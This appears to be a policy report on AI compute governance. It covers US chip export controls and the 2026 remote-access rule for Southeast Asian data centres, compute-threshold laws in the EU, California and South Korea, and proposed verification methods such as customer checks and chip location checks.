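The same study found that researchers could do more with a few chips than they assumed. Pythia-1B's original developers trained the billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a better-tuned program could train it on four newer GPUs in 18 days. That much compute is enough to study many questions about how models learn, but a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of times as much. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, according to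 Stanford's index.

In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, respondents were more likely to name a lack of talented people than a lack of compute as their main constraint (*The Main Resource is the Human*, 2023). Most of them were not trying to train large language models, and the survey took place before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

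*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins of the University of Oxford, is the main study of differences between countries. It sorts countries into three groups based on where the largest public cloud companies offer GPUs. The "Compute North" hosts chips powerful enough for training, the "Compute South" hosts older or weaker ones better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" host none. A later count by the same researchers found AI data centres in only 32 countries.

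The study focuses on where chips are located because governments can most easily regulate machines on their own territory. It is less useful for predicting who can train a model, since a start-up in a Compute Desert can still rent chips abroad. The census also counts cloud locations rather than chips, so it doesn't distinguish small sites from huge ones, and it leaves out private clusters.

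## How do US export controls reach clusters in the region?

The US government claims authority over a cluster in Johor even if a Taiwanese company made its chips, a Singaporean company owns them and they have never been in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced AI chips need a licence and for whom. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

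### How US law follows a chip abroad

BIS relies on the "foreign direct product" rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that US law can cover a product made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if its maker used American designs, software or equipment. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC makes them partly with American tools, so the rule covers nearly all of them. A chip stays under US control inside a foreign server, even after the first buyer resells the server.

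US export controls depend on the customer as well as the destination. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026, after changes to other rules had made it unclear. The same requirement covers companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes.

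US export controls also reach some Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910 chips in any country might break its rules, because it presumed that Huawei had them made without the required licence (Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025)). A Malaysian operator that switched to these chips would therefore still face a legal risk.

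### How BIS sets the performance limits

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For the H100, this is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832. The 16-bit speed is half as high, so multiplying it by 16 gives the same result. BIS uses the highest result at any precision. Nvidia's B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, so it counts as 3.4 H100s under the export controls but only about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

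The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, making it harder to get around the limit with several smaller chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from routing chips through them.

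Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 and very fast memory. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it to China anyway, largely because of that memory. In August the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the sales revenue, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases.

In January 2026 BIS went further and opened the way for the H200, which has over six times the H20's TPP. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a change from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The faster Blackwell chips did not qualify. The conditions for an H200 licence show how much BIS can ask of a buyer as well as a seller:

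- The chips a supplier exports to China under the policy can have at most half the total TPP of those it ships to American customers (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep military and other banned users from reaching the chips over a network.
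- The applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government collects a 25% duty on them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It put 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand, in a first tier with few restrictions. India, Singapore, Malaysia and most other countries would have faced national limits on imports of advanced chips. Each company in those countries could have bought chips with up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

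One reason for the rule was the speed of construction in Malaysia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that the country had been adding about three gigawatts in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He was right about the customers, but the build-out was slower than he described, since Malaysia's data centres were still using less than half of that power in August 2026.

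The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. The administration had no replacement ready, so for 18 months Chinese companies could not buy advanced chips but could apparently rent them abroad. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS only warned that foreign cloud providers could be put on the Entity List for training Chinese companies' models if the models might support weapons programmes or military intelligence.

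### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts rentals of computing power to Chinese companies. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides or will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

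"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. The limit is very low by frontier standards. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would take over ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, though they could train a model like India's Sarvam 105B in four weeks. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance arranged to rent from Aolani in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, over 100 times the limit.

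Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so an operator can't get around the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among several sites. Renting through a middleman doesn't work either, because the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

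The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already over the limit must get a licence by about 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

The main exemption is for recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok, and it could protect part of ByteDance's capacity in Johor. The system must only rank, filter or suggest content, and somebody must report the arrangement to BIS. Lawyers describe the exemption's scope differently. Holland & Knight apply it to the computing power that a customer uses exclusively for recommendations, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies it to a data centre that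 provides computing power only for that purpose. On WilmerHale's stricter reading, ByteDance could lose the exemption if a single large chatbot ran in the same building.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It would therefore still allow a Chinese developer to rent Nvidia chips in Virginia from a willing American company.

### Who has to check the customers?

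The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for knowing who their customers' customers are. A company that sells servers to a data centre must collect the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

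This will be difficult in Johor, where a building's operator may not know who uses the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that confidentiality agreements also bind most operators. Suppliers now have a strong reason to refuse customers who won't say who uses the chips.

BIS also now says that its 2023 licence requirement always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company had remote use of over 50% of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. If ByteDance uses most of Aolani's Malaysian cluster, chip shipments to the cluster may have needed a licence all along, although Nvidia said the deal complied with US rules. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close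 loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Tom's Hardware).

BIS's legal power to do all this is in doubt. WilmerHale point out that BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. An explicit power over remote access, in that bill or another, would remove most of the doubt.

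Few operators are likely to test US export controls in court. A Malaysian company with no American offices might be hard to prosecute, but it would still need to buy Nvidia's future chips.

### What changes for Southeast Asian data centres

The same rule created a second licence requirement, for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of smuggling higher than normal. It applies whoever the customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will weigh national security, the strength of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

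American companies are exempt from this second requirement if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports listing the chips, the quantities and the users. In December 2026 the position for chips such as the H200 and B200 was as follows:

| Where the chips are going | US licence |
|---|---|
| A company in China | Required: case by case for the H200, normally refused for the B200 |
| A Malaysian or Singaporean company in Malaysia | Required, case by case |
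| An American company in Malaysia, without large Chinese customers | Not required, but monthly reports |
| A local company in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia or India, without large Chinese customers | Not required |
| Any foreign data centre that rents over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Required, case by case |

The exemption gives Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle an advantage in Johor over local companies such as YTL, which must wait for a licence before expanding. It will probably increase the American share of the market. American operators still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

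The cost to Malaysia depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants. In the worst case estimated by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, data centres are disrupted for six months and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. This would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Operators that depend on Chinese tenants, such as DayOne, have much more to lose than the economy as a whole.

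### How governments in the region have responded

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to follow the US rules (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*), and the ministry plans to notify all 117 approved projects. But he also asked Washington for evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, saying Malaysia had received none and could not "simply accuse" them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

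Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a trade permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. (The Straits Times gives the date as July 2026.) Because the permits cover only chips leaving Malaysia, the government can't use them to track who brings chips in or who uses them. It now plans to make data centres disclose how many US-controlled GPUs they have, and expects to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

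Malaysia is preparing to warn data centre operators not to host or serve companies that the United States has blacklisted. One company under scrutiny is Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL data centre in Johor (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Megaspeed denies evading US controls.

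The penalties that could back up the rule help explain Malaysia's caution. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, tighten chip licensing for them or lower their status in its export-control system.

Singapore's ministers have said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it won't let companies use Singapore to evade them. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

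The controls affect Japan and South Korea mainly as suppliers. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) predicted that the long-term effect of the first US rules would depend on whether other chip-making countries adopted similar ones. Japan followed in 2023 by restricting exports of chip-making equipment. South Korea has more to lose, because Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory to China and have factories there. The US controls of December 2024 cut off sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the two companies now need annual US licences to bring American tools into their Chinese factories.

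India benefited from the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited its chip imports, and it is not among the five countries in the new rule. It has sought more American chips, and in a joint trade statement in February 2026, India and the United States promised to increase GPU sales.

### Beijing's own restrictions

China also limits what its companies can buy. In mid-2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking or remote shut-off functions in the H20. Nvidia denied building in any such functions, but officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

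The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to follow Beijing's later instruction to use Nvidia chips only for operations abroad. They now need Beijing's approval to import an H200 and Washington's approval to rent a large amount of computing capacity in Malaysia.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters argue that controls preserve an American lead in compute that China can't overcome on its own. The Council on Foreign Relations bases this case on a forecast that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's by 2027. If so, American exports are the fastest way for China to catch up. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory at the end of 2025, so the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have raised that total by a third. High prices for smuggled servers and complaints from Chinese developers suggest that the controls are causing a shortage.

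Critics reply that a shortage helps Chinese chipmakers. While Nvidia's legal sales in China collapsed, Huawei's estimated output rose by about three quarters in 2026. China's switch to its own supercomputer processors after 2015 is a precedent. But memory limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so selling H200s to China would do little to slow its production in the next year or two. Such sales might do more to slow the move of Chinese software away from Nvidia.

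The argument that export controls lose sales for US companies is weaker than it was. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in 2025, mostly on H20s it could no longer sell, but demand elsewhere now exceeds supply, so it can sell other customers most of the chips it would have made for China. The strain on allies is easier to document. Morrison Foerster reports that partner governments and industry protested before the AI Diffusion Rule ended. The new rule avoids national limits but lists Singapore, a close US partner, as a smuggling risk.

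The February 2027 deadline could provide better evidence. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than their Chinese rivals do. If BIS refuses most licences and the two companies fall behind both those rivals and the Americans, lost compute would be the likely cause. A wider gap between Chinese and American models alone would be weaker evidence, because American companies are also making their models harder to copy. If Moonshot and Alibaba keep pace despite the refusals, either companies are getting around the rule or compute matters less than the rule's supporters think.

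The critics' claim will take longer to test. If Huawei's output in 2028, without smuggled parts, were several times the 1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects, that would suggest forecasters have underestimated how fast China can replace American chips. It would not prove that the controls were responsible, because Beijing has favoured Chinese chips even when Washington was willing to sell.

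## Can governments use compute to oversee AI development?

Besides using export controls to decide who can get AI chips, governments can use compute to find out who is able to train a powerful model and to attach safety duties to the training. The European Union, California and South Korea place legal duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. These thresholds work well for identifying the few largest developers. Oversight is harder where a cluster falls under several governments, as many in Southeast Asia do, because no single government can see both the chips and what the customer does with them.

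### Why compute is easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument for overseeing AI development through compute. Developers make AI from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm almost for free, and nobody can reliably get the copies back, but a chip is a physical object that only one developer can use at a time. Large clusters are detectable because they need so much power and cooling, and their owners can deny people access. Officials can count the chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them.

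These properties let governments monitor AI development, for example through an international register of chips. Governments can also influence who gets compute, such as by giving it to universities or safety researchers. They can enforce rules by refusing chips to violators, or by requiring chips that run very large jobs only if several parties agree. The researchers who wrote the paper disagree about which of these measures would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which such rules would affect.

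Sastry and colleagues think regulating models only after release is not enough for the worst risks. A finished model can run on a few chips, and thieves can copy it, so finding every copy is much harder than finding the cluster that trained it.

In the Asia-Pacific in 2026, large data centers are easier to detect than the chips they use. Epoch AI tracks the Nusajaya and Horinger sites from satellite images, but its median estimate is that enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 to equip about eight data centers the size of Horinger.

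A company can be shut out of a data center if the owner cooperates, as when the operator Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings. But this only limits access to chips, and governments cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are published, as Moonshot has done with Kimi K3.

Owners can measure their compute precisely, but outsiders can't, as the conflicting estimates for China show.

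The concentrated supply chain is still the strongest source of government power over AI development. Besides TSMC, the chain depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The United States and its allies can use this dependence, but Malaysia and India cannot. China is building a separate supply chain that only Beijing controls, although its output is still small.

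### Three laws with compute thresholds

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Other conditions | None, the law presumes "systemic risk" | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Cutting-edge technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on basic rights |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Manage risks over the system's whole life, protect users, report to the ministry |
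| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026, with at least a year's grace period |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU also has a lower threshold: the European Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on these duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. AI Singapore, which builds its SEA-LION models from Llama, Gemma or Qwen, probably uses far less than that.

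The EU AI Act applies to models offered in Europe, including those from Asian developers. On 29 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security. Over 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

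California's compute threshold includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped independent audits and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Z.ai earned far less than $500 million in 2025, so it would not face the heaviest duties even if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

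South Korea sets its compute threshold in a government decree, so ministers can change it without a new law. Cooley (2026) describes the duties, and ZDNet Korea reports the two extra conditions. The government can fine a company only if the company ignores an order to correct a violation.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the ministry said no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. On compute alone this was wrong, because Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok 4's training used five times the threshold. The ministry may have thought that Grok failed another condition, or counted only compute that developers had disclosed.

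Here is where some of the models in earlier sections fall, going by estimated compute alone:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (United States) | 5 × 10^26 | California and South Korea, 10^26 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 2.2 × 10^25 | EU systemic risk, 10^25 |
| LongCat 2.0 (China) | 1.0 × 10^25 | On the EU systemic-risk line |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 1.7 × 10^24 | EU general-purpose, 10^23 |
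| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7.2 × 10^23 | EU general-purpose, 10^23 |
| Fugaku-LLM (Japan) | 3 × 10^22 | None |

A South Korean developer would have to use about 60 times as much compute as SK Telecom used for A.X K2 to reach the country's threshold. The government's planned frontier project could be the first South Korean project to do so.

### What other Asian governments use

Japan, China, India and Singapore regulate AI without a compute threshold. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties. India's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments. Singapore publishes voluntary frameworks and a testing toolkit called AI Verify.

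China is much stricter, but its rules apply to public services. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment before launch. A model that a company uses only internally can avoid these requirements, however large it is. An early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", as Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

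### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism of thresholds in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". South Korean companies have raised a similar objection, according to ZDNet Korea. The ministry replied that compute was only one factor in its judgement, but it has not proposed an alternative measure.

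Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk. They defend it as an initial filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely, not for deciding what safety measures those models need. Tests of a model's abilities are better for that decision, but nobody can run them before the model exists. A developer can easily estimate training compute in advance, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the data or the code. A threshold also exempts small companies, which can't afford such large runs. This is a good answer to Hooker as long as the filter catches most of the dangerous models, but three changes since 2024 have made that less certain.

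Training has become more efficient, so a compute threshold meant to cover models at a fixed level of ability has to fall over time. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues found, a developer in December 2026 can match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 with less compute than Sarvam used for its 105-billion-parameter model.

Developers also train models further after the main training run. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this later training out of a model's compute total because it usually added about 1%, and never more than 14%, in the large models they knew of. Reinforcement learning has made that advice out of date. The EU and California count later training, but its compute is harder to measure, especially when a model generates its own training material.

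The last change is that a model can do better by using more compute to answer each question, and no threshold counts that compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Extra reasoning can improve a weak model only to a limited extent, however. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. It also points out that a threshold including inference would depend on how each customer used the model, so the developer couldn't know in advance whether the threshold applied.

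More and more models exceed the compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would pass 10^26. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany have pressed for a higher EU threshold to help their own companies. The European Commission can change the threshold by itself but had not committed to doing so by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

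Raising the compute threshold would keep the regulator's attention on the most capable models, but lowering it would catch smaller developers as they reach abilities that used to be rare. Since a single threshold can't do both, regulators could keep a high one for automatic duties and add a power to designate smaller models that do well on dangerous tasks. A bill introduced in South Korea in August 2026 would let the government designate models that threaten national security or public safety, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

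### Who governs a chip in Johor?

Authority over a compute cluster can be split among several countries, as with the one ByteDance arranged to rent from Aolani. Nvidia designed its 36,000 B200 chips in the United States, a Singapore company owns them, they are in Malaysia, and the customer is Chinese.

| Government | What it can see | What it can forbid | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (chip designer) | Licence applications and the customer checks that chip suppliers collect | New chip shipments, and large rentals to Chinese companies | A licence for the existing rental by February 2027 |
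| Malaysia (host) | Buildings, electricity and water use | Construction, power connections, and chip exports without a permit | Energy and water standards, and GPU counts under planned rules |
| Singapore (owner) | Company registration and accounts | Fraud, such as lying about where servers will go | Records, during an investigation |
| China (customer) | The model, once ByteDance registers it for public use in China | Public release in China, and imports of the chips | A security assessment, and data that ByteDance holds abroad |

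At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, these chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 36 days. None of the four countries has a national law that would require ByteDance to report the run because of its size. A 2023 executive order created such a rule in the United States, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union might be the first government entitled to be told about the training, and only if ByteDance offered the model there.

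Washington has the most power over the cluster because Aolani will want more Nvidia chips, whose export the US can restrict. But it can't send inspectors into a Malaysian building without permission. Malaysia could stop the training immediately by cutting off the electricity, but it doesn't know what the chips are being used for. If Amazon owned the chips instead, Washington could also use a law that compels American companies to hand over data stored abroad. China has similar powers over its own companies.

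*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between where a country's AI compute is, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. In this case, those are Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, respectively. The study covered nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training.

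The three questions are useful because a country can be independent on one level but not another. Japan hosts and owns ABCI 3.0 but needs Nvidia for its chips, while Huawei's Horinger campus is Chinese on all three levels. The study doesn't consider who the customer is, which matters most in Johor.

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that keep data and operations in the customer's country. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, finds that these services can increase local control but often just change how a country depends on foreign suppliers. A sovereign cloud in Malaysia with Nvidia chips would still need American permission to expand.

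### Ways to check who is doing what

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes requiring companies that rent out compute to verify who their customers are, as banks must. Providers would identify anyone renting more than a set amount, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. This would be fairly cheap because few customers need thousands of chips. The main weakness is reselling, since an operator like DayOne may not know the final user. The checks also miss developers that own their clusters, such as Huawei and xAI.

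Governments can require owners to report the size and location of their clusters. A 2023 US executive order required this for clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. Horinger would be over that limit, while Zhangbei and HANGANG would be under it. Malaysia plans a similar rule that would make data centres disclose their GPUs. Reporting costs the owner almost nothing, but a government has to trust the reports or inspect the sites, and a list of chips doesn't show what anyone is training on them.

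In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer 2 milliseconds after sending the number, the chip is at most 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster. With several servers, an inspector can narrow down the chip's location, though *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that network checks are not sufficient on their own.

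*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking chips' locations with features that advanced chips already have, so the main expense would be servers and staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible within two to four years. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. These checks could give Malaysia the evidence of re-exports it has asked Washington for. They would not detect remote access, because the chips in Johor are where they should be. Someone might also fake a chip's location by extracting its key and answering the check from another computer. The checks could also make Chinese buyers even more suspicious of Nvidia, which Beijing has already questioned about tracking.

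Satellites can find large undeclared sites, and a research institute like Epoch AI can afford to monitor dozens of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, and six of them include satellites. But satellite images don't show who uses a building, and they become less useful as an agreement's limit on cluster size gets lower.

Researchers have proposed chips that record their own work, which would show what a cluster is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as the most transparent option, but one that has unsolved technical problems and might require replacing existing chips. A government with its own engineers is also much harder to check than a company. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control how companies run AI models and found none adequate against a technically advanced state.

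In Johor, customer checks and cluster reporting would be the most cost-effective forms of oversight. With both, Malaysia would know how many chips it hosts and who rents them, provided the checks covered every reseller down to the final user. Satellite images add little where the data centers are already public knowledge. They are more useful for China, where foreign governments can't require reports.

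### Do such rules protect the companies with the most compute?

Critics worry that compute rules will strengthen the few companies and countries that already have the most chips. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks and recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and giving companies ways to challenge decisions.

The cost of testing is a weak objection to compute thresholds, because a developer that can afford roughly $140 million for a 10^26 FLOP training run can also afford to test its model. California's revenue limit further protects smaller companies.

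The objection is much stronger against licensing. The new US rule, for example, gives American cloud companies an advantage over YTL in Malaysia. Rules that limit who gets chips also let one government decide which foreign developers may compete with its own. That government may have good security reasons for the rules, but they still help its companies.

### Could countries share compute?

Smaller countries could reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers by pooling compute. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute think tank, proposes this for countries other than the United States and China. It argues that rules have little effect if a country has no fallback when a foreign supplier withdraws. A shared cluster would provide that fallback without each country having to build its own chips, cloud companies and models. European countries already fund supercomputers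 jointly through the EuroHPC programme and divide the computing time.

Pooling the region's existing public machines would achieve little. HANGANG, ABCI 3.0, NANO 4, ASPIRE 2A+ and Setonix together have about 17,000 H100e, just over 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even if they could work as one machine across thousands of kilometres of sea, a 10^26 FLOP run would take more than five months, and every other user would have to stop using them.

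A new shared cluster makes more sense. Several governments together could afford one as large as South Korea's planned frontier project, which would have about five times the compute of those machines combined. Japan, South Korea or Australia could host it without a US licence, as long as Chinese companies didn't rent much of it. The partners would still need Nvidia's chips, and they would have to trust the host not to cut them off in a crisis. They would also have to agree on what to train, which is difficult when each wants a model for its own languages.

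A shared centre for testing models might be an easier place to start. California's law provides for a public cluster, CalCompute, to support research and safety testing. Testing takes far less compute than training, but most governments in the region lack the hardware to run the largest open models at scale. A shared centre could test a model like Kimi K3 for all its members, including those with no compute threshold or regulator of their own.
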